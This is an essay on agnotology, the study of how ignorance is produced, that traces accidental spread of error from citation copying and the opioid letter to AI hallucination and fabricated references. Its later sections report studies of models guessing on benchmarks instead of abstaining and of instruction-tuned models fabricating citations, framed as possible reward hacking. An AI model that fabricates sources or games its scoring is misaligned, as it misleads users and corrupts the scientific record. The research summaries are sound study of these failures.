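# Agnotology and AI: how generated text produces ignorance without anyone intending it

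## What is agnotology, and why apply it to generated text?

Agnotology is the study of how societies produce and maintain ignorance, whether on purpose, by neglect or through the ordinary working of their institutions. It is the counterpart of epistemology, the study of how people come to know things. The historian of science Robert Proctor wanted a word for the study of why people do not know things they could have known, and in 1992 the linguist Iain Boal coined it from Greek roots. The field took shape with *Agnotology* (Proctor and Schiebinger, 2008), a collection of essays that grew out of two workshops and covered subjects from cigarettes and military secrecy to Native Americans' lost knowledge of fossils.

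Agnotology's question of how ignorance is produced also applies to generated text, meaning text that a program such as ChatGPT has written wholly or mainly by itself. The program can produce a reference to an article that nobody ever wrote. A scientist can paste it into a paper, and the next reader may take it for real. Usually nobody involved meant to deceive anyone, so this resembles some of the field's less famous cases more than its best-known ones.

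### Three kinds of ignorance

Proctor's opening chapter divides ignorance into three kinds, a division he admits is somewhat arbitrary.

Ignorance as a native state is the ignorance everyone starts with, such as what infants have not yet learned and what science has not yet found out. Scientists tend to like this kind of ignorance because it gives them a reason to do research, and they often cite it in grant applications.

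Proctor calls one kind of ignorance a lost realm, selective choice, or a passive construct. It comes from the limits of attention, since nobody can study everything and studying one thing means neglecting another. Proctor adds that people can't always return to what they neglected, because money goes elsewhere, documents burn, and the people who knew about it die.

Ignorance as a strategic ploy, or active construct, is ignorance that people deliberately create in others. Examples include trade secrets, military classification and propaganda.

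Real cases can fit more than one of these categories. During the Second World War, researchers discovered magnetic stripes on the ocean floor. The stripes were useful for hunting submarines, so the military kept them secret until the 1950s. They were also good evidence for continental drift, and Proctor thinks geologists could have accepted the theory years earlier if they had known about them. The secrecy was deliberate, but the geologists' ignorance was a side effect. Ignorance can also be good. Courts want jurors who know nothing about the case beforehand, and a right to privacy lets people keep others ignorant of their personal lives.

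### The tobacco campaign

The standard example of actively produced ignorance is the American cigarette industry's campaign. By the early 1950s there was strong evidence that cigarettes were killing tens of thousands of people a year. According to Proctor and Schiebinger's volume, the companies responded by spending millions of dollars to persuade smokers that nobody had proved it. They dismissed epidemiology as mere statistics. When experimenters painted tobacco tar on the shaved backs of mice and the mice developed cancer, the industry conceded only that smoke contained "mouse carcinogens". Meeting the industry's standard of proof would have required experiments on human beings, which would have been unethical.

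The companies also paid for research of their own. In 1954 they announced a Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later the Council for Tobacco Research, with full-page advertisements in 448 newspapers. Galison and Proctor estimate in *Agnotology in Action* that $450 million went through the Council up to the 1990s and produced more than 7,000 papers. Most were on virology, genetics, biochemistry and immunology, and very few concerned smoking. Much of the science was good, and scientists with Council money went on to win at least ten Nobel Prizes. The Council told its grantees to publish whatever they wanted, which was safe because it had picked topics that posed no threat to cigarettes. The bias is visible only when the papers are taken together, or in the internal documents where industry people called the Council a "front" and a "shield".

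Paying for science also meant the companies could always call for more research, which made anyone who said the matter was settled look opposed to inquiry. A sister body, the Tobacco Institute, sent doctors a newsletter full of other possible causes of disease, with articles such as "Lung Cancer Rare in Bald Men". Journalists tried to be balanced by ending stories about new evidence with the Institute's denial, which helped the companies even if the journalists didn't mean to.

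The most famous document of the campaign dates from 1969. Someone at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, probably in marketing, proposed advertisements with text defending smoking and wrote, "Doubt is our product". The proposal described doubt as the best means of competing with the "body of fact" in the public's mind, and a way to establish a controversy. SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* offers only an educated guess about who wrote it, but reports that the plan led to a set of advertisements for Kool cigarettes, which the company tested on focus groups. Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute was just as frank in a 1972 memo (Proctor dates it to 1971), which SourceWatch also quotes. He wrote that the industry's strategy for nearly twenty years had consisted of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it".

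Tobacco companies used the doubt to defend themselves in court when smokers who had fallen ill sued them for failing to warn of the dangers. In the "no proof" defence, they argued that the science was still unsettled, so there had been nothing definite to warn about. In the "common knowledge" defence, they argued that everybody had always known cigarettes were dangerous, so smokers had only themselves to blame. To argue both, the companies had to claim that ordinary people knew of the dangers long before science had proved them, and the industry's expert witnesses testified to that effect.

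The evidence that Americans commonly knew smoking causes lung cancer was weaker than it sounded. Some 90 percent had heard the claim in the 1950s, but that doesn't mean they believed it. Galison and Proctor point out that people had also heard about aliens in Area 51. In a 1966 poll, fewer than half of American adults regarded smoking as a major cause of lung cancer. Forty years later, a US court found that the major cigarette makers had violated federal racketeering law, in a case about decades of misleading the public. Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, et al* reports that an appeal court upheld the findings in part.

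### The peacock flower

Londa Schiebinger's chapter in the 2008 volume is about a loss of knowledge that no campaign caused. In 1705 the naturalist and artist Maria Sibylla Merian published a book on the insects of Surinam, then a Dutch colony. She noted in it that enslaved African and Indian women used the seeds of the peacock flower to induce abortions, so that their children would not become slaves. A British naturalist in Jamaica and a French one in what is now Haiti independently reported the same use.

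Gardeners successfully grew the plant in Paris, Leiden and London, but knowledge of what it could do never took hold in Europe. In 1727 Hermann Boerhaave, the leading authority on Europe's medicinal plants, recorded "no known virtues" for it, although Amsterdam's professor of botany had written the notes to Merian's book two decades earlier.

Schiebinger finds several causes. The planters, officials and naturalists in the colonies were mostly men, and they wanted drugs that would keep soldiers and traders alive. Governments wanted growing populations. Surgically trained obstetricians were pushing out the midwives who knew the herbs. When physicians began to test drugs systematically, they left out abortifacients, so the herbs became more dangerous to use and easier to dismiss. Proctor comments that quite possibly nobody ever decided to ignore or destroy the knowledge.

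That is a conjecture, and it can be overstated. *Selective Memory* (Sponsel and Schiebinger, 2011) discusses the same history in harsher terms. Schiebinger says there that Europe "villainized" the knowledge, rather than simply forgetting it, during "an intense power struggle". The Prussian government felled the savin trees in Berlin's Tiergarten because women used their oil to end pregnancies. The explorer Alexander von Humboldt learned of remarkably safe abortive herbs on the Orinoco and chose not to pass them on. So people did make many decisions, but there seems to have been no single decision to keep Europe ignorant, and no body like the Council for Tobacco Research to carry it out. The forgetting was also incomplete, since Schiebinger met people in the Caribbean in the 2000s who still used such herbs.

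### How the definition narrowed

Both stories fall within agnotology as its founders defined it. Proctor called for the study of the "conscious, unconscious, and structural production of ignorance", and the preface to Proctor and Schiebinger's volume lists inadvertent neglect and unquestioned tradition alongside secrecy and the destruction of documents. Many later definitions keep only the conscious part. Carrier (2020), in *Agnotological Challenges*, for instance, uses the concept to mean "the active creation and preservation of ignorance". The tobacco case is probably part of the reason, since it has identifiable culprits and an archive. More recently, Proctor and Schiebinger (2025), in *Ignorance Unmasked*, added deep fakes, data obsolescence and the algorithmic amplification of misinformation, along with further cases of industrial deception.

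The fullest argument for taking the passive kind seriously comes, oddly enough, from the same Martin Carrier. Kourany and Carrier (2020), in *Science and the Production of Ignorance*, complain that Proctor lavished his attention on deliberate ignorance and left the rest relatively unexplored. They define passive ignorance as an unintended by-product of choices that researchers make, and sort it by where the choice lies:

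- In the focus of research. Western drug companies long neglected bacteriophages, viruses that kill bacteria, because no one could patent them.
- In the conceptual framework. Cancer researchers who thought of a tumour as a collection of mutated cells overlooked the tiny tubes that connect those cells, though the tubes were plainly visible.
- In the method. Early trials of HIV drugs excluded patients who took other medicines. That made for clean results about people unlike the drugs' future users.
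- In the make-up of the research community. Primatologists were mostly men until the 1970s, and they missed how much of a group's order depends on its females.

No one in these examples had to lie or hide anything. Kourany and Carrier do not think such choices are generally open to criticism, because researchers have to select what to study. They ask only that people become aware of the options and consider their values when choosing.

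The errors in generated text look most like this passive kind, although one could dispute whether "production of ignorance" is the right name for them. To see how these errors arise and spread, one needs a rough idea of how models generate text.

### What a language model does

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "The capital of France is", nearly all of the probability goes to "Paris". The software picks a token, usually one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text until the answer is complete.

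A model learns from a training corpus of text such as web pages, books, scientific papers, encyclopedias and computer code. During training, the software predicts each next token in the corpus, compares its prediction with the actual token, and adjusts billions of internal numbers to make the actual token more probable. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and answer questions. The finished model consists of these numbers. It can reproduce some passages word for word, but it has no stored documents to consult and generally no record of where a given statement came from.

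A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a language model produces, largely because of how developers train and test models. If a doctor asks for an article on a narrow question, the model may cite one that does not exist, with authors who work in the field, a real journal, a likely year and a plausible title. The false reference looks just like a true one. Omissions are as hard to spot. If a summary leaves out that a drug has worked only in mice, the reader can come away with the wrong idea even though every sentence is correct.

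Many systems now add retrieval, which means they search the web or a private collection when a user asks a question and give the model the documents they find to answer from. The model then has newer facts, and the reader often gets links to check. But the answer also depends on the quality of the documents, and the model can still misreport them.

### How an error gets out

A false statement in a private chat misleads at most one person, unless that person passes it on. It can spread further by four main routes.

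A reference to a made-up article spreads most directly through scientific papers. A researcher in a hurry pastes it into a bibliography, and neither the referees nor the editor look it up. Once the paper is published, other authors can copy the reference from it. A scholarly index may then create an entry for the made-up article because papers cite it.

Generated text reaches more people, and faster, through search engines. People publish generated pages on the web, search engines index them, and a chatbot with retrieval may draw on them for its answers. When little else has been written on a subject, a single generated page can be most of what a searcher finds.

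Errors get into reference works when an editor pastes generated text into a Wikipedia article, or when a library adds a generated book to its catalogue. Readers trust these sources partly because they assume someone has checked their contents.

Developers build new training corpora from papers, encyclopedias and the rest of the web. A later model can learn an error from these sources and repeat it without looking anything up, in an answer with no link to the page where the error began.

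## How did errors spread by accident before language models?

Scientists and journalists passed on false statements long before language models existed, mostly without meaning to. They didn't need a plan or a budget like the tobacco industry's. Authors copied references from one another, cited papers for things those papers did not show, and repeated claims until they looked established. Researchers have measured some of these habits, which gives a baseline for later counts of errors in generated text.

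### References that authors copied

Simkin and Roychowdhury (2003), in *Read before you cite!*, used misprints to test whether authors read the papers they cite. They looked at citations of a famous 1973 physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless, which had been cited about 4,300 times. 196 of these citations contained a misprint, but there were only 45 different misprints, and one wrong page number appeared 78 times. Most likely, people copied the reference from someone else's list, including the misprint.

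The same numbers give a rough ceiling on how many citers consulted the original. Call the number of distinct misprints D and the total number T. At least T − D = 151 of the 196 citers copied, because they repeated a misprint that someone else had already made. Give the other 45 the benefit of the doubt and assume that they had the original in front of them when they slipped. The share of readers, R, is then at most:

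R ≈ D / T = 45 / 196 ≈ 0.23

Some of those 45 presumably made their slip while copying, so the real share of readers among the 196 is lower. *Theory of citing* (Simkin and Roychowdhury, 2011) explains why the estimate can still hold for citers in general. On average, people copied each misprint 151 / 45 ≈ 3.4 times. Someone who copies a reference doesn't know whether it contains a misprint, so people should copy correct references just as often. Every reference taken from the original then leads to about 3.4 copies, so the originals again make up about 23 percent of the total.

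A simple model refines this. Each new citer finds the paper in somebody's reference list, consults the original with probability R, and otherwise copies the entry. Either way, the citer may introduce a new misprint, with a small fixed probability. If N is the total number of citations, the model gives:

R = (D / T) × (N − T) / (N − D) ≈ 0.22

A correction for the limited number of citations lowers this to 0.17. The formula gives values between 11 and 58 percent for twelve well-known papers, and a pooled analysis gives a median of 18 percent. These estimates are the basis for the claim that only about 20 percent of citers read the original.

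I put less weight on that number than on the finding that scientists copy references. A scientist can read a paper and still paste the reference from a colleague's list, and Simkin and Roychowdhury admit they cannot rigorously rule this out. They do define a reader generously in one respect, by including anyone who took the citation details from a trusted database.

Another difficulty is that people can make the same misprint by chance. The 2003 paper put the odds of this at one in 10,000, but a single wrong digit in a four-digit page number allows only about 36 possibilities. The 2011 account uses one in fifty. With fifty equally likely misprints, 196 people who had never copied anything would also have produced no more than fifty different ones, but each would have appeared about four times, while the most common one actually appeared 78 times. The best evidence of copying is therefore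 how unevenly the misprints were repeated, and the ratio of D to T is less reliable than it looks.

Simkin and Roychowdhury also found that some authors had repeated their own misprints, or a co-author's, which raises the upper limit for the 1973 paper to 29 percent. They checked 88 supposed misprints against the articles themselves and found that 16 were database errors. The method works only for famous papers. For a paper with ten citations, they estimate from their model that about four of the citers had read it.

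Copying can spread changes of meaning as well as wrong page numbers. Simkin and Roychowdhury describe an earlier study in which Hoerman and Nowicke examined a passage that two sociologists had misquoted in three places. Seven later papers cited the sociologists and quoted the same passage, and six of them repeated all three distortions.

### References that do not support the claim

A quotation error occurs when an author cites a real work for a claim that the work does not support. A "quotation" here is any use of a source, even if the author doesn't repeat its exact words. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, pooled 46 studies that checked a total of 32,074 quotations in medical texts. They estimate that 16.9 percent were wrong in some way (95 percent confidence interval: 14.1 to 20.0).

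About half of these were major errors, in which the source did not support the claim at all. Major errors made up 8.0 percent of all quotations. In one example, authors stated that immediate memory stays intact in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited sources that did not mention the syndrome. A typical minor error was a reference to "42 patients" where the source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The total also includes secondary quotations, in which an author cites a paper, such as a review, for a finding that it took from another paper.

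The error rate has not improved since the 1980s. The same researchers' earlier review, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), found a higher rate, 25.4 percent, but the difference comes from how the two reviews counted. Many studies report how many references they checked but not how many quotations, although authors often use one reference for several claims. For those studies, the 2025 review estimated the number of quotations from an average of 1.56 per reference. The same adjustment lowers the 2015 figure to 17.0 percent. Studies that needed no adjustment had an average error rate of 21.5 percent, so the 2025 review's figure of 16.9 percent may well be too low.

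Results also vary so widely between studies that, by the review's calculation, a new study could plausibly find anything from 5 to 46 percent. Journals with a higher impact factor had only slightly fewer errors.

A quotation error doesn't make the claim false, and Baethge and Jergas say there is little firm evidence about how much harm such errors do. Their percentages are also hard to compare with counts of fabricated references, whose titles belong to no existing work. A quotation error involves a real paper, and one reference can produce several errors, so 17 percent of quotations is not equivalent to 17 percent of references or papers.

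### How repetition made weak evidence look strong

A single wrong reference usually does little damage, but the effect can be much larger when many authors rely on the same few papers. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced this for a claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The claim was that patients' muscle fibres produce β-amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that this protein damages the fibres. Greenberg searched the medical index PubMed for every paper in English that addressed the claim. He found 242 papers with 675 citations among them, and recorded what each author had cited and why.

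Four papers with experimental data supporting the claim, all from one laboratory, had become authorities. Six other papers contained data that weakened or refuted it. In three of those six, independent laboratories had examined a total of 35 patients. They found no affected muscle fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the rest, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres. Yet 94 percent of the 214 citations to these ten papers went to the four supportive ones. Researchers rarely cited the critical data, even though nobody had published a rebuttal of it.

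Support grew mostly through papers that had no data on the question, which Greenberg calls amplification. He counted 220,553 chains of supportive citations leading from one paper to the next, and 95 percent of them ran through four review articles by a single research group. Tentative wording also became definite. One paper had suggested that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" in the disease, and a later one cited it while stating as fact that the deposits come first. Three later papers cited another study as confirmation, although it had found the protein in none of the fibres of three patients and in only a few fibres of two others.

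Greenberg also obtained nine funded grant proposals from the US National Institutes of Health, and eight contained distortions of these kinds. He did not test the claim experimentally, and he could not know anyone's motives. Some of the distortion may have been deliberate, but many authors may not have known about the critical data, because no review article mentioned them. Repeating the accepted view also made it easier to publish and win grants. Greenberg studied only one claim, so his paper can't establish how common the pattern is.

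The misuse of a letter about opioid painkillers probably did more harm. In 1980 Jane Porter and Hershel Jick wrote a five-sentence letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine* about 11,882 hospital patients who had received at least one narcotic. They found only four reasonably well-documented cases of addiction among patients with no history of it. They did not follow patients after discharge and had no data on people who took such drugs at home for chronic pain.

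*A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction* (Leung, Macdonald, Stanbrook and colleagues, 2017) found 608 citations of Porter and Jick's letter. Eleven other letters that the journal published at about the same time had a median of 11 citations. Of the 608 articles, 439 (72.2 percent) cited the letter as evidence that addiction was rare in patients who took opioids, and 491 (80.8 percent) did not mention that Porter and Jick's patients had been in hospital. One article, which CBS News quotes, described pain patients with no history of abuse as "literally at no risk for addiction". The letter existed only in print until 2010, so many people who cited it may never have seen it.

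This case was only partly accidental. The Association of Health Care Journalists notes in *A cautionary tale* that citations of the letter more than doubled in 1996, when the opioid OxyContin entered the market. Its manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, trained sales representatives to say that the risk of addiction was below one percent and to cite the letter. Purdue thus used a mistake to sell its drug that many doctors and researchers were repeating without a commercial motive. NPR Illinois (2017) reported that Jick regretted how others had used his letter. Leung and colleagues believe that the citations contributed to the opioid crisis by easing doctors' fears of addiction. That seems likely, but a count of citations cannot show how many prescriptions the letter led to.

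### References to nothing, and sources that copied each other

References to nonexistent works also predate language models. *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* (Mogull, 2017) quotes a warning by Franz Ingelfinger, a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, that the sources in medical papers may be "occasionally even imaginary".

The best-known imaginary source is "The art of writing a scientific article", supposedly by Van der Geer, Hanraads and Lupton. The publisher Elsevier invented it to show authors how to format a reference. Pieter Kroonenberg, a retired Dutch statistician, noticed it in a journal's instructions because the first author's name resembled a former colleague's, but he could not find the article. Harzing and Kroonenberg (2017) report in *The mystery of the phantom reference* that 398 works in the citation index Web of Science cited it.

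Nearly 90 percent of these were conference papers, most of them in Elsevier's own Procedia series. The template for such papers ended with the made-up reference as an example, and some authors apparently typed over the rest and forgot to delete it. Harzing could open twelve of the most-cited papers on the list, and eight of them used the phantom reference to support a statement on an unrelated subject, which the template doesn't explain. She guesses that numbered references hide such mistakes, since a reader sees only a "[1]", and that a software bug may have added to them. Retraction Watch (2017), in *The “phantom reference”*, contacted several of the citing researchers, who all attributed it to some kind of mistake.

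The error was rare, occurring in less than 0.5 percent of the nearly 85,000 Procedia papers, but it persisted even after newspapers in several countries covered the story. When Harzing (2019) repeated the search two years later in *The phantom reference strikes again*, the count had passed 500.

Misprints can create phantom works too. Simkin and Roychowdhury once reported on more than 24,000 papers in a physics dataset, and later discovered that 5,735 of them were only misprinted references to other papers. These were citation-only entries, which are index records created from citations without a corresponding document.

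Outside science, a made-up fact can acquire a genuine source through circular reporting, in which several sources seem to confirm a claim but have all copied it from one another. In 2008, as a private joke, an American student named Dylan Breves edited Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to say that the animal was also known as the Brazilian aardvark. By the time Eric Randall told the story in *The New Yorker* in 2014, British newspapers had used the name, and the Wikipedia article cited one of them, the *Telegraph*, as evidence for it. Wikipedia asks its editors for published sources, which in this case made the joke look better founded. The journalists who repeated the name presumably did not know that Breves had invented it.

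### What language models inherit and what they could change

Researchers who paste in generated references without checking them, and later authors who copy those references, are acting much like people who cited the 1980 letter without reading it or copied the wrong page number. Baethge and Jergas note that AI may pass on quotation errors already in the written record, but may also help detect them.

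Corrections were slow before language models, and there is no obvious reason for them to be faster now. The *New England Journal of Medicine* added a note to Porter and Jick's letter in 2017, 37 years after publishing it. *Post retraction citations in context* examines citations of a 2010 study that its authors retracted in 2014 because of misrepresented data in the images. Of 33 articles from 2015 and 2016 that cited the study, most did so favourably. Some were probably in preparation before the retraction, and the study's authors still stood by their conclusions, but a retraction evidently does not stop a paper from gathering support.

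Language models could most directly change how easily mistakes are made, and therefore how many there are. It took a publisher's template and hundreds of inattentive authors for the phantom reference to reach 398 citing works. A model can write a new false reference on any subject in seconds, for anyone who asks.

A generated reference can also be more plausible, because it can fit the claim that needs support. Elsevier's example had little to do with the papers that cited it, and it implied that the journal had 163 volumes, an unusual number for its field.

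Most of the older errors also began with a real document. A sceptical reader could open the 1980 letter and see that it was about hospital patients. A wholly invented source can't be opened, but in one way the error is easier to catch, because a search for the title should fail. However, someone has to run that search for each new title. Harzing could find almost all citations of the Van der Geer reference at once because it was nearly the same every time.

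## Why do language models state falsehoods and leave out qualifications?

Language models learn some falsehoods from the many mistakes in their training corpora. But *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model would produce falsehoods even if every sentence in its corpus were true. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. The paper gives two causes: some facts follow no pattern, so a model can't tell the true version from a plausible invention, and developers mostly judge models with tests on which a guess scores better than "I don't know".

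The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

### Facts that appear only once

Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns that recur constantly in the training text, but birthdays follow no such patterns. Einstein's birthday appears on so many pages that a model can learn it by repetition, while a less famous person's may appear in a single obituary or not at all.

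The number of facts that appear only once in a training corpus gives an estimate of how many are missing from it. Suppose that 20 percent of the birthday statements in a corpus concern people whose birthdays appear there just once. By a statistical rule that goes back to Alan Turing, roughly 20 percent of the birthday statements in new text of the same kind will concern people whose birthdays the corpus lacks. After its first stage of training, a model imitates how often such text states a date, so it produces dates for these people too, and for each of them 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

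In words, the hallucination rate is at least about as high as the share of training facts that appear exactly once. In symbols, with a probability of at least 99 percent:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here err is the share of the model's answers that are false, and N is the number of training examples. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the corpus answers exactly once, divided by N. |E| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to its more likely answers and how often those answers occur in the training text. The first stage of training pushes δ towards zero, because when δ is large, rescaling the model's probabilities is enough to improve its predictions.

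For birthdays, |E| is 364. With a singleton rate of 20 percent, 100 million examples and perfect calibration, the bound is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015, or about 18 percent. With a million examples it drops to about 8 percent, so the bound is useful mainly for large corpora.

Kalai and colleagues treat a language model as a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above some threshold. They show that the model's rate of false output must be at least about twice this classifier's error rate, minus some correction terms. A calibrated model has to produce errors where no classifier could separate true statements from false ones.

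In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) ran simulations in which hallucination rose roughly linearly with the share of facts that appeared once. In some cases they halved the hallucination rate by giving extra weight to about 6 percent of the training examples. This made the model less well calibrated, which fits the role of δ in the formula.

The theory has limits. Its first version, Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), did not cover questions or abstention (declining to answer). *Innovation* (2026) notes that, without a further assumption about probabilities, one of its bounds gives no information once the corpus is large enough relative to the statements it leaves out. The newer bound covers questions and abstention, but it still implies errors only for calibrated models, and later training can make a model less calibrated.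 Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, do sums with a calculator and otherwise output "I don't know". Such a program would never hallucinate, but few people would find it useful.

### Tests that reward guessing

After this first stage, developers train the model further, partly to reduce false answers. According to Kalai and colleagues, many false answers remain because of how developers score models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so even a wild guess scores better on average than admitting uncertainty.

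They propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If an answer has probability p of being correct, its average score is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The average score for answering is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points, so an answer given with 60 percent confidence scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, and the model should abstain. Under plain scoring, the same guess scores 0.6 on average.

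| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Average score at 60% confidence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain scoring) | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

(The 2025 paper prints the cost at t = 0.75 as 2, which is a slip, since its own formula gives 3.)

The researchers examined ten influential benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could rate that response below one that contained hallucinations. The designers probably did not mean to encourage falsehoods. Right-or-wrong scoring is simple to apply, and the guessing it rewards looks like the kind of unintended by-product that Kourany and Carrier trace to a choice of method.

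*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the argument published in *Nature*, adds experiments. It compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, was more accurate, answering 20.6 percent of the questions correctly against 16.0 percent for GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered 76.8 percent wrongly, against 20.8 percent for GPT-5-mini, which abstained on most questions. If each wrong answer lost a point, o4-mini would score −56 out of 100 and GPT-5-mini −5.

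In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues ran the same questions on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Their reported scores imply that these models answered between about 28 and 47 percent of the questions wrongly. The researchers then added a simple check in which each model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. Wrong answers fell to between about 9 and 20 percent, but accuracy also fell, by 3 to 13 points, so a developer who wanted the highest accuracy would leave the check out. When the questions stated how abstentions would count, the check improved every model's score at every threshold. Without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

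A model can also become more accurate without guessing much less. Live in the Future, a secondary source, reports that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, had the highest accuracy so far on a knowledge test by the company Artificial Analysis. It answered 57 percent of the questions correctly, but its "hallucination rate" was 86 percent. That rate can only be a share of the questions the model did not answer correctly, which implies that the model answered about 37 percent of all questions wrongly.

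### How much could better scoring achieve?

OpenAI's summary of the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) disagree in *Incentives or Ontology?*, arguing that a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, only continues patterns in text. They argue that it has no representation of the limits of its knowledge, so it has no basis for abstaining, and that rewards can't give it one. To support this, they tested a "Licensing Oracle", a separate program that checks a model's claims against a structured store of facts and forces the model to abstain when a claim fails the check. They report that it prevented all false answers in their tests.

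That experiment shows that an external check can work, but it doesn't rule out other methods. GPT-5-mini abstained on 63 percent of the SimpleQA questions and made roughly a quarter as many errors as o4-mini, so developers can evidently change how often a model guesses. The two camps also disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, since both hold that learning to predict text is enough to produce falsehoods.

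*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) raises a more serious problem with abstention as a remedy. A model can withhold its wrong answers without also losing many right ones only if its confidence separates the two, and good calibration doesn't guarantee that. A model that attaches 60 percent confidence to every answer, and is right 60 percent of the time, is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for finding the errors.

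Researchers measure this separation with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Published values for realistic factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. In a simulation with an AUROC of 0.71, Yona and colleagues had to discard 52 percent of the correct answers to cut the error rate from 25 to 5 percent. At 0.85 the loss was still about 28 percent, and it became negligible only at 0.95 or above. Yona and colleagues would rather have models answer and express uncertainty, so that users keep the correct answers and get a warning when an answer is uncertain.

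These figures are evidence against both sides. They are well above 0.5, so models do carry some usable information about their own errors, contrary to Ackermann and Emanuilov. But they also suggest that new scoring rules would make models withhold many correct answers along with the wrong ones, at least until models get better at telling the two apart.

Training models with such rules creates other problems. *KARL* (2026) reports that right-or-wrong rewards suppress abstention entirely, while a fixed scheme of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error can lead a model to abstain on every question. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), however, reports that moderate rewards for abstention reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

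### An invented reference, piece by piece

The argument about facts that appear only once in the training data does not explain fabricated references well. Authors publicise their work, so a real article usually appears several times in a corpus, on web pages, in CVs and in other papers' bibliographies. Kalai and colleagues concede in the *Nature* version that references should therefore have a low singleton rate. They suggest that the errors may come from how models represent references, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

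Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations*, take apart a reference that a model generated during a 2025 study. It credits Schleider, Abel and Weisz with a 2022 article, "Single-session interventions for mental health: Current status and future directions", in the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*, volume 18, pages 351–378. No such article exists, but nearly every part of the reference has a basis in something real:

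- Schleider has published research on single-session interventions for teenagers' mental health, and the other two have published with Schleider.
- The title shares words with the titles of papers these authors did write.
- The journal is real, volume 18 fits the year 2022, and the page numbers fit the volume.
- The DOI, an identifier that publishers assign to each article, begins like others from this journal but leads nowhere.

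Next-token prediction would produce this sort of mixture. Once the model has generated Schleider's name, the names of regular co-authors become likely, and once it has generated the journal and year, the right volume becomes likely too. Each piece fits the ones before it, but no step checks whether the whole reference exists. Joe Shockman of Grounded AI, a company that checks references, calls such composites "Frankenstein" citations. An expert in the field may find one more convincing than a layperson would, because the expert recognises the names.

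Some references are only partly invented. The computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac found that a paper in a dental journal cited work under his name that he did not recognise. The cited title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but the reference named *Nature* as the journal, and its DOI did not lead to the preprint. One of the paper's authors attributed the mistake to a suggestion from a language model.

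Naddaf and Quill also describe an experiment in which researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, write six literature reviews on mental-health disorders. The model fabricated nearly 20 percent of the 176 references. Of the rest, 45 percent contained errors, often in the DOI.

Asking a model for sources can make it fabricate more. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to models whose weights are public. A third of the questions had no correct citation. Naboulsi compared base models with versions that developers had trained further to follow instructions and please users. The fabrication rate was 4.8 percent in the base models and 56.7 percent in the further-trained ones. Requesting citations raised the rate sharply in the further-trained models but not in most of the base models, and the increase was 47.8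 percentage points larger in the further-trained group. The effect was smaller, but still present, when citation requests were compared with prompts that only asked for a longer answer.

Naboulsi asked whether this was reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a stand-in for the real goal while doing worse on the goal itself. People who rate answers rarely look up the references, so training could reward fake references as much as real ones. The study does not settle the question. Before collecting data, Naboulsi predicted that further training would increase fabrication most where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, but it didn't. The models may have fabricated citations simply because they were instructed to supply them. They were also smaller than the leading commercial models, so the percentages may not apply to those.

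### Real sources that do not support the claim

A model with retrieval can copy a title and link from a page it has found, so it is less likely to invent them. But it still writes the sentence that cites the page, and that sentence can go beyond what the page contains. This is a quotation error, the kind Baethge and Jergas counted in medical papers. Retrieval also doesn't remove the incentive to guess. When a search finds nothing useful, a test that grades answers only as right or wrong still rewards guessing over abstaining.

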